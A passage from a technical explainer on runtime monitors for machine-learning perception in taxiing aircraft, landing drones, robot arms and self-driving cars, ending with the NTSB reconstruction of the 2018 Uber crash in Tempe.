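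The team produced the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets them. They used the AGREE tool to check that the stated guarantees of the parts fit together, and Resolute to organise the evidence into a safety argument. The proofs cover how the system responds to a position estimate, but not whether the estimates from the GPS receiver or the edge detector are correct. In the same slides, Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

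### Tests at the wrong time of day

The team trained a network only on morning images and used it at 4 pm so that it would perform badly. It steered the aircraft unsafely when run without the monitors, but the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe when they were in use. The team also trained a network only on afternoon images and used it at noon. The system again slowed or halted the aircraft when the predicted cross-track error became too large.

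These tests match the failures in Fremont and colleagues' simulations well, because the defect came from a realistic gap in the training data. They show that the design can work when the position monitors are working properly. Cofer presents individual runs, not rates of false alarms or missed detections, so the tests give little idea of how often the system would stop unnecessarily. A harder test would combine a faulty network with a lost GPS signal and a misleading centreline.

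### Mapping the failures in advance

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and their collaborators looked for the conditions in which a network steering a taxiing aircraft fails, so that an onboard monitor could recognise them. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, reports on a similar centreline-tracking system in X-Plane.

Each simulated run down the runway took about three minutes, so one simulator could complete roughly 480 runs a day. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model to predict how far the aircraft would stray under given starting conditions. The model divides the conditions into regions and fits a simple formula in each. After every run, the program updates the model and chooses the next conditions to test, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure.

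Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline. With a limit of 40 feet (12 metres), about half did, and runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it. The 40-foot limit is eight times the deviation that Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet allows. The network had trained on images from 9 am, and its success rate at the 40-foot limit was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and later ones contained the aircraft's shadow.

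### Rules about time

The onboard monitor, R2U2, checks rules in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "throughout the last 10 seconds" to ordinary logic. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, explain that it can run as software or on a programmable chip. A typical rule is

¬H[10 s](p > c ∧ θ > 0)

H[10 s] means "at every moment of the last 10 seconds", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and c is a distance near the right-hand edge. The monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft has been near that edge and pointing further right throughout those 10 seconds.

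The delay prevents alarms over errors that the controller would soon correct. But at 5 m/s and 10 degrees off course, the aircraft moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds, so the engineers must set c far enough from the edge.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) lists 28 requirements for the monitor. For example, the network's outputs must not freeze or jump, the steering must not oscillate, and the image must not be too dark or blurred. The system may also operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. This time limit is crude because it rules out overcast afternoons, when there is little shadow, and allows operation after 2 pm, when the paper's results show performance dropping.

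Together, the 28 rules can cause many false alarms. If each independently gave a false alarm in one run out of 1,000, and any alarm stopped the aircraft, about one run in 36 would end in a needless stop. For this reason, He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations.

The rules would also miss the aircraft that is 8 metres off the centreline when the network reports about 1 metre. Most position rules use the network's own estimates. One rule compares the estimate with the navigation system's position, but only when tracking starts. He and Schumann include a navigation component such as GPS, though they do not treat its measurements as verified.

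*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into those that check operating conditions, those that check for unfamiliar inputs, and those that check for abnormal model behaviour. The NASA rules cover operating conditions and abnormal behaviour, and Cofer's confidence monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs. All of these monitors can indicate that an estimate is doubtful, but only another measurement of its position can show that the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline.

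### Dirt on the lens

The statistical model was more useful for camera faults, where the monitor can examine the image directly. He and colleagues placed a black square at different points in the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made no difference in many places, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or close to the front wheel.

A conventional program finds the blocked parts of the image and compares them with a map of the sensitive regions. It adds up the blocked areas, giving more weight to those in sensitive regions, and the temporal rules check whether the resulting risk stays high. If it does, the monitor can switch to a fallback, such as estimating position from speed and direction, or stopping and contacting a remote operator. The monitor doesn't shut down the network for every spot because that would cause many false alarms.

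He and Schumann added a second network to the fallbacks. It performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switched to it when dirt covered a region critical for the first network. Another rule limited how often the system could switch back and forth.

The two networks also had different weaknesses on different sides of the runway, and some rules choose between them using the estimated cross-track error. Switching on that estimate is riskier than switching because of dirt, since a wrong estimate could select the wrong network. The evidence for both kinds of switching comes from simulated failures, and dirt that lets light through or smears the image might affect the networks differently from a black square.

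### Allowing for errors of a known size

If engineers know how wrong an estimate can be, they can design for the worst case. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treated the network's estimate as the true state plus a bounded error. They calculated whether any sequence of such errors could push the taxiing aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. The original controller failed this test, but versions with retuned settings passed. Retuning a controller can therefore compensate for some perception errors, even though Fremont and colleagues found no fault in this one when it had the true position.

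But a bound that covered the failure at the runway intersection, where the aircraft left the runway, might be too large for any controller to meet. *GUARDIAN* (2026) calculates how far a limited disturbance of the camera image could shift the network's estimate, and filters the steering commands accordingly. This suits deliberate attacks that change each pixel slightly, but it is less suited to shadows, which change part of the image a great deal.

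*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of possible positions and headings, chosen to contain the true position and heading with a specified probability. A shield then allows only actions that are safe for every member of the set. The probability is based on test images, so distribution shift can make it wrong. For example, a network never exposed to afternoon shadows could produce a small set that leaves out the true position.

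Proofs about the network are also limited, because they cover only images that a model of the camera can produce. In the 2021 work on the Cessna, this model was a second network trained to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, so that a verification program could analyse camera and controller together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses a small taxiing network, TinyTaxiNet, as a test case for this kind of analysis.

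### A camera as the backup for GPS

By 2026, researchers were also working on the reverse arrangement, in which a camera backs up satellite navigation. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues explain in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) that civil aviation requires sensors that do not fail for the same reason, and position estimates with a measure of their uncertainty. For example, jamming can block GPS but does not affect a camera.

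Their network marks the centrelines, stop lines and pavement in each image. A conventional program draws what the camera should see from various candidate positions on an airport map. A filter compares these drawings with the network's output and combines the result with speed and heading from other sensors. Because the system compares the whole scene with a map, intersections and curves can help it, whereas TaxiNet failed at the intersection.

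In 60 simulated test runs at Ohio University Airport, the median error was 0.07 metres across the taxiway and 1.95 metres along it. The system also estimates its uncertainty, and Prince and colleagues adjusted these estimates using separate data. After the adjustment, the estimated probability that a region contained the aircraft differed from the actual frequency by 4.5 percentage points on average. The estimates are useful for deciding when to trust the camera, but they don't establish safety in rare cases. The median error doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst runs, and the probabilities might be less accurate at a real airport than in the simulator that produced the training data.

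If GPS fails, the aircraft also loses the best independent check on its camera. It can still compare the camera's output with inertial sensors for a short time, then slow down or stop. Prince and colleagues describe autonomous taxiing as unsolved. Boeing (2025) has tested automatic taxiing with a real aircraft. Michael Klein, Boeing's chief engineer for the tests, called them a stepping stone to a more realistic and complex airport environment.

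### When the aircraft cannot stop

Stopping is a good fallback on the ground because the brakes work even if nobody knows exactly where the aircraft is. A stopped aircraft can still block a runway, but there is time to call for help. An airborne aircraft has to keep flying, and its backup controller needs at least its attitude, speed and height, and often its position.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of collision avoidance in the air. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around another aircraft. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and selected one. The tests included a deliberately defective network. The backup planner was much more complicated than a brake. The monitor could check the backup planner's routes only because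 the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio.

Camera-based landing has no equally simple source for the aircraft's position if GPS is unavailable. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from GPS receivers, which use more satellites than they need and look for one whose signal is inconsistent with the others. In the landing system, a network locates points on the runway in the image, and a monitor checks whether they all fit one possible aircraft position. This can expose a single misplaced point. If the network shifts all the points consistently, for example by mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway, they can still fit a single position, and the monitor will accept that wrong position.

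## A drone choosing where to land: how well bad perception can be detected

A drone that loses its navigation over a city has to find a place to land, and its camera may be the only way to distinguish a lawn from a road. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) studies this problem for a drone that delivers defibrillators. The drone is about a metre across, weighs 7 kilograms and flies at 120 metres. If it fell from that height, it would hit the ground at about 175 km/h.

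The drone has a series of fallbacks. It hovers if it briefly loses an outside service, and returns to base if it permanently loses communication but can still navigate. If it no longer knows its position but can still steer, it looks for a safe place to land. If that is impossible, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

On the researchers' five-point severity scale, a parachute lowers the rating for hitting a person from 4 to 2. It leaves the rating for causing a road accident at 5, because a drone that drifts down onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash. The drone therefore has to find a place away from roads before it opens the parachute. Guerin and his co-authors proposed that regulators give this method more than minimal credit only if a runtime monitor checks its machine learning.

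### Choosing a zone and checking it

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built and tested such a system. A neural network assigns every pixel of the camera image to one of eight categories, including road, building, tree and low vegetation. It was trained on 200 photographs of cities, taken from about 50 metres up. The full image would take about a minute to process, so the system shrinks it first.

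A conventional program then rules out every point that has a road, car or building within a safety radius. It groups the remaining points into candidate zones and ranks them, with low vegetation best and trees worst because a tree can hide what is below it. The program made no errors when given the correct labels for the training images, so the danger comes from the network's errors, as with the taxiing aircraft.

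The monitor checks the zones in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is. The basic monitor crops each zone it checks from the original photograph and runs the network on it again at full resolution. This can reveal a road that was lost when the image was shrunk. But because the rerun uses the same network, it will probably repeat any error not caused by low resolution.

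The researchers tested the system on 70 photographs from other video sequences, both unaltered and with five artificial disturbances. They gave each zone a hazard score of 1 if it actually contained a road, car or building, and at most 0.5 if it did not. The table shows the results for the basic monitor, with the last two columns giving the average reduction in hazard compared with opening the parachute on the spot.

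| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Reduction from choosing a zone | Further reduction from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.502 | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.396 | 0.144 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.327 | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.321 | 0.026 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.500 | 0.134 |
| Faulty pixels | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.519 | 0.087 |

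Both the choice of zone and the monitor reduced the average hazard in every condition, but the monitor still accepted many unsafe zones. The published rates imply that about 36 percent of the candidate zones in the unaltered images were unsafe, as were about 10 percent of the zones that the monitor accepted. In fog, these shares were about 52 and 32 percent. The drone would land in the highest-ranked accepted zone, which is probably safer than the average accepted zone, but these results are still far from the reliability that a flight over a city requires. The researchers concluded that existing monitors are not robust enough for critical systems.

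### Confidence scores

The simplest way to detect a doubtful output is to use the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a score z for each category, and the softmax function turns these scores into numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a pixel gets scores of 2 for grass, 1.5 for road and 0 for tree. The softmax values are then 57, 35 and 8 percent. A basic monitor raises an alarm if the highest value is below a threshold.

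The landing researchers added a version of this check that accounts for the consequences of confusing one category with another. It considers every category with a softmax value above 25 percent. The monitor rejects a zone for doubt between grass and road, but not for doubt between a tree and a person, because the drone may land on either with a parachute.

Softmax confidence detects inputs that lie near the boundary between two categories, but it misses confident errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to use softmax values unmodified. The values must add up to 1 even if the object belongs to none of the categories. They also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11.5 and 10 would give the same percentages as before. A related detector, the energy score, instead uses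 the logarithm of Σ e^(z_j), which also reflects how high the scores are overall. Unfamiliar objects often have low scores.

### Disagreement between networks

Another method is to train several networks separately and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. Such an ensemble is expensive, so the landing researchers used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. For each pixel, the monitor calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the road score. In the 2021 design, it accepts the pixel as safe only if

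μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit of 0.125 is the score road would get if the network split its confidence equally among the eight categories. With a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the total is 0.11 and the pixel passes. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the total would be 0.17 and the monitor would reject the pixel. The error bars on the F-15's network were based on a similar idea.

Disagreement between versions of the network can reveal inputs for which the training data didn't determine the answer, but it misses errors that every version makes. If the scores for a pixel follow a normal distribution, more than 99 percent of them lie below μ + 3σ. That percentage describes only how the network's output varies, so it can't be read as the probability that the pixel isn't road.

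In the first trials, the network failed on a photograph taken at sunset, and the monitor flagged much of the road that the network had missed. But Guerin and colleagues acknowledged that the monitor missed many regions containing roads. Adding dropout made almost no difference in the larger test of 2022, perhaps because only two layers of the network used it, which left little room for variation. The monitor still rejected 81.6 percent of the unsafe zones in unaltered images, but the extra time per image rose from 2 to 35 seconds.

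The softmax check had a larger effect, but not always a good one. With shifted pixels, it raised the share of unsafe zones rejected from 69.5 to 80.8 percent, but also the share of safe zones rejected from 14.1 to 25.4 percent. The monitor's contribution to safety fell from 0.134 to 0.053, because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with only a worse zone or the parachute. With 70 images, some of these differences may be due to chance, but they illustrate why Guerin and colleagues judge a monitor by its effect on the whole drone as well as by the share of errors it detects.

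### Distance from the training data

Other detectors compare the new input with the training data. They usually work with features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network calculates from the image, because distances between raw pixels mean little. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average list for one category in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, separately and together. The distance is measured relative to the features' usual variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, and they vary independently, a difference of 5 is five standard deviations in the first and half a standard deviation in the second. The monitor calculates the distance to every category and raises an alarm if even the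 smallest is too large.

This can detect unusual combinations of features that are each normal on their own. It misses errors on images that resemble the training data, such as when the network labels a grey gravel path as road or a grey road as gravel.

A method that needs less computation records the range of each feature over the training images of a category. These ranges form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm if any feature of a new image falls outside it. Because the monitor checks each feature separately, it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range. One odd training image can also stretch the box. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found that training images the network misclassified often had this effect. One network in the study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out such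 images when building the boxes raised the share of errors detected from 75 to 77 percent on average, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

### Comparing many inputs at once

A single image may look normal even when conditions have changed. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, therefore compare a whole batch of recent inputs with the training data. One of their measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

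D = max over v of | F_train(v) − F_field(v) |

F(v) is the share of inputs in which some feature, such as brightness, is at most v. If 30 percent of the training images and 80 percent of recent images are no brighter than a certain level, the distance D between the two sets is at least 0.5. The system continues if D is small and hands control to a person or another system if D is large. The monitor cannot decide until it has collected enough inputs.

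This suits gradual changes such as nightfall or a lens getting dirty, but it is no use against a single bad frame. It is also slow. In one demonstration, Aslansefat and colleagues used a window of 1,500 samples. A camera taking 10 frames a second would need two and a half minutes to fill that window, which is too long for a falling drone.

The distance can also be a poor guide to accuracy. On one artificial data set, a simple classifier's accuracy was as low as 51 percent, but estimates from five distance measures ranged from 76 to 99 percent. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tried the method on objects cut out of driving photographs, in 23 categories. Distance and accuracy were correlated. For example, road barriers varied a lot in appearance and had the lowest accuracy, 76 percent. But they had divided the photographs at random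 into training and test sets, so the test contained no real change in conditions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that varied categories are harder than that the method can detect drift. They also did not set an alarm threshold, and their program was too slow to use in a moving car.

Engineers use such indirect measures because the correct answer is usually unavailable during operation, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Predictions of movement are an exception. If a network predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, the car can check the prediction three seconds later. The National Academies suggest using these checks to keep adjusting the network's uncertainty estimates while the car drives.

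### Conformal prediction

The detectors so far produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data and comes with a guarantee. It needs a calibration set of n images with known labels that were not part of the training data. For a classifier, one common version works like this:

1. For each calibration image, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax value of the correct label. The score s is high when the network gave the correct label little confidence.
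2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new image, output every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration images and an α of 1 percent, q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 0.9, the output set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 10 percent. One patch of ground might get the set {grass}, and another {grass, road}. The drone can then avoid any patch whose set contains road.

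The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. The new image's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one. However, a bad network produces large sets, and the drone then finds few places to land.

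Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a vehicle. It fails under distribution shift, for example if all the calibration images come from sunny days and the drone lands in fog. It can also fail because the drone picks the zone that looks safest, which favours zones where the network has mistaken a road for grass. Engineers would have to calibrate on zones the drone would have chosen, not on random patches of ground.

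Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average. If 5 percent of all images contain fog, the sets could contain the correct label every time in clear weather and only 80 percent of the time in fog, and the average would still be 99 percent. The guarantee also applies to the unit the engineers calibrated on. If that unit is a pixel, the sets would leave out the correct label for about 100 pixels, on average, in a zone of 10,000. Calibrating on whole zones makes more sense for landing.

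### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect a network's wrong outputs. Many detectors instead look for out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a network is right about familiar inputs and wrong about unfamiliar ones. Such a detector raises an unnecessary alarm when the network is right about an unfamiliar image, and it misses the error when the network is wrong about a familiar one.

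They illustrate the first case by brightening photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classified 93.7 percent of the originals correctly. At brightness levels 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. Nobody can say at which level the photographs become "out of distribution". Suppose a detector perfectly separates originals from level 2 photographs, and the network receives equal numbers of both. The detector would flag about 76 percent of the network's errors, but 80 percent of its alarms would be for photographs the network had classified correctly.

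Their main experiment used 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some contained objects from categories that the network did not know, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some were deliberate attacks. They tested two networks on each set, which gave 54 scenarios, and simulated a perfect detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even with unknown objects, which the network can never classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network made those errors on familiar images. The detector missed more errors in the scenarios with altered images or attacks, and many of its alarms there were unnecessary.

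Which monitor looks best also depends on whether it is meant to detect errors or unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including softmax confidence, the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and feature boxes. Feature boxes clearly detected the largest share of errors, but they did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who relies on published results for unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong monitor for detecting errors.

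An input can also be unfamiliar for different reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a system that recognises traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples, because of how engineers set up the training. A check on the car's location would deal with the Chinese sign but not with the other two cases.

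Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful. Ferreira and colleagues advise engineers to list the kinds of input that could cause trouble, such as fog, unknown objects and failing sensors, and to test how well the monitor detects errors under each. The landing results support testing each kind separately, since the same monitor rejected 94 percent of the unsafe zones under motion blur but only 66 percent in fog.

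### Novelty that the features leave out

Most of these detectors depend on the network's own features, which can make a new kind of object impossible to detect. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some other respect, its features will look normal.

Suppose, for example, that all the roads in the training photographs are grey and all the vegetation is green. The network can then separate them by colour alone, without features for texture or painted lines. A green cycle lane would get nearly the same features as a lawn, so the network would label it as vegetation with high confidence. Dropout would probably change little, and both the Mahalanobis distance and the feature boxes would indicate normal grass. More varied training data make this less likely, but nobody can guarantee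 that the data vary in every respect that will matter.

Testing also cannot establish in advance how well a detector will recognise new objects. The test requires examples of such objects, but once engineers have them, they will usually want to train the network on them, and the objects are then no longer new. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but the result applies to unfamiliar objects the drone meets later only if those objects resemble the ones held back.

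According to the National Academies' finding 3-7, the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment, particularly when the components must detect novelty or detect that the vehicle has left its operational design domain. The main assumption is that the training data vary in all the important ways that new or out-of-domain inputs will. A detection rate measured before release therefore reflects known kinds of novelty. Detectors for leaving the domain are somewhat easier to test, because engineers can often list the conditions that take a vehicle outside it, such as nightfall or snow, and independent teams can collect examples of each.

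### Why most alarms are false

A detector can have good error rates and still be useless if real errors are rare. Let r be the share of frames in which the network makes a dangerous error, h the share of those frames that the detector flags, and f the share of other frames that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

rh / [rh + (1 − r)f]

Suppose a car's network gets one frame in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and a detector catches 95 percent of these errors but also flags 5 percent of the good frames. Over 10,000 frames, it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 530 is real. At 10 frames a second, that is about 1,800 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable and would endanger the cars behind it. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5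 percent to about 0.01 percent.

The landing drone avoids this problem because it checks only a few zones, and about a third of them are unsafe. That is why 81 percent of the basic monitor's rejections in unaltered images were correct. If a monitor had the same hit and false alarm rates in the car example, only about one in 1,300 alarms would be real. The share of correct alarms in a published test is therefore a poor guide to a different use unless errors are equally common in both.

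One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, runs of three or more would occur only about four times an hour. If each dangerous error also lasted exactly three frames, there would be 1.2 such errors an hour. The detector would flag all three frames in 86 percent of these cases, and about one in five runs of alarms would indicate a real error.

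But successive frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each false alarm has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 false alarms form about 360 runs an hour, about 230 of which last at least three frames. Only about one alarm in 200 would then be real. Requiring repeated alarms helps against random flicker but not against a shadow that stays in view.

Waiting for three frames at 10 frames a second also delays the response until 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. An error that lasts only two frames never triggers a response. Longer waits suppress more false alarms but leave less time for braking, a problem that contributed to one of the robotaxi crashes in the next section.

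False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. Like the taxiing aircraft, a car can slow down to get a better look. The National Academies recommend this when a network can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. Easing off the accelerator is tolerable much more often than braking hard. This works when there is time to look again, as there is for an object far ahead.

### Failure detectors for robots in 2025 and 2026

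Much recent work on detecting failures concerns vision-language-action models. These are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", directly into robot movements. Researchers mostly test them on robot arms, but monitoring them is similar to monitoring a car driven by a single large network.

Recent studies confirm that unfamiliar inputs don't always cause failures. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the lighting, camera angle, instructions, layout and other conditions in 1,400 simulated runs of a robot arm. The robot still succeeded in 751 of them, so a monitor that stopped it whenever conditions were unfamiliar would have been wrong more than half the time.

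One detector, which looks for unfamiliar inputs, flagged 85 percent of the changed scenes and 6 percent of the normal ones. It flagged every change of camera angle but only 61 percent of changes in layout. A second detector uses the robot's movements and the model's internal features to estimate the risk of failure. After 60 actions, it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 85 percent of the time. Without the internal features, the figure is 79 percent.

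Other detectors use similar signals. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of both successful and failed runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the model's successive plans agree where they overlap, so it can also detect erratic movement. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that changes during the task, because even successful runs look riskier at some moments than at others.

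These detectors are fast because the robot's model has already calculated the features they use. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that simple detectors of this kind matched or outperformed monitors that use a separate vision-language model. A separate model takes more computing time, but it may have features that the robot's model lacks. A detector that uses only the robot's own features can miss novelty that those features don't capture.

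Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address two weaknesses of earlier work. Most detectors come with a guarantee about false alarms but none about missed failures, and researchers rarely check whether the alarm comes before the failure. Their method looks for an alarm threshold that satisfies

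P(false alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

The early detection rate counts only alarms raised at or before the moment of failure. The engineer chooses the limits α and β, and δ is the accepted risk that the threshold breaks one of them. The researchers also trained the detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the signs that precede a failure rather than those that follow it, such as a bowl on the floor. This improved early detection on unfamiliar tasks by up to 30 percent compared with the best earlier learned detector.

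On familiar tasks, both limits held in every experiment for which the method found a suitable threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 percent of such experiments, depending on the set-up. Other detectors did much worse, at 0 to 21 percent. Even so, the new method's results show how much a statistical guarantee can weaken when new situations differ from the calibration data.

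These detectors also have an easier task than a monitor in a car. Researchers count false alarms per run, not per frame, and failures are common. In the work by Zhu and colleagues, 46 percent of runs failed. At that failure rate, about 94 percent of the alarms from a detector with 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms per run would be correct, compared with one in 530 in the car example. A robot arm that stops for a false alarm also usually loses only a little time, whereas a car that stops in fast traffic creates a new hazard.

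## Two robotaxi crashes: a suppressed response and a harmful fallback

Needless braking can cause a crash, so designers of self-driving cars have good reason to make a car confirm a hazard before it brakes. Uber's engineers programmed their test cars to block emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, without braking hard before the impact. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then dragged her along the road during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

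### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and one Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence from the car's own records in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

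| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating | None |
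| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

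The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### How a new label erased her path

Uber's system predicted an object's path using its recent positions and a goal based on its classification. The system usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

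Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate a velocity from a single position, so after each change it treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist. She was walking towards the car's path the whole time, but no prediction put her in it until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

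A correct label might not have been enough either, because the system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Crossings outside crosswalks were foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings.

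The sensors had located Herzberg early enough for the car to make an ordinary stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before it hit her. Steady braking at about 4 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s².

The changing labels were themselves a warning. NASA's monitor for a taxiing aircraft checked that the network's outputs did not change suddenly, and a similar rule could have slowed Uber's car when the labels kept changing. Labels for distant objects probably change often, so the response would have to be mild.

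### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the system then blocked the planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber said it used action suppression because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

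If the danger remained after one second, the system braked up to its limit, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. By a simple calculation from the recorded speeds, it would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph if it had started braking immediately, within Uber's limits. Much of that remaining speed is due to the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph and the energy of the impact to about a third of what it actually was. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes and the chance that a slower car would have given her time to get clear.

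### The factory brakes

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. It turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

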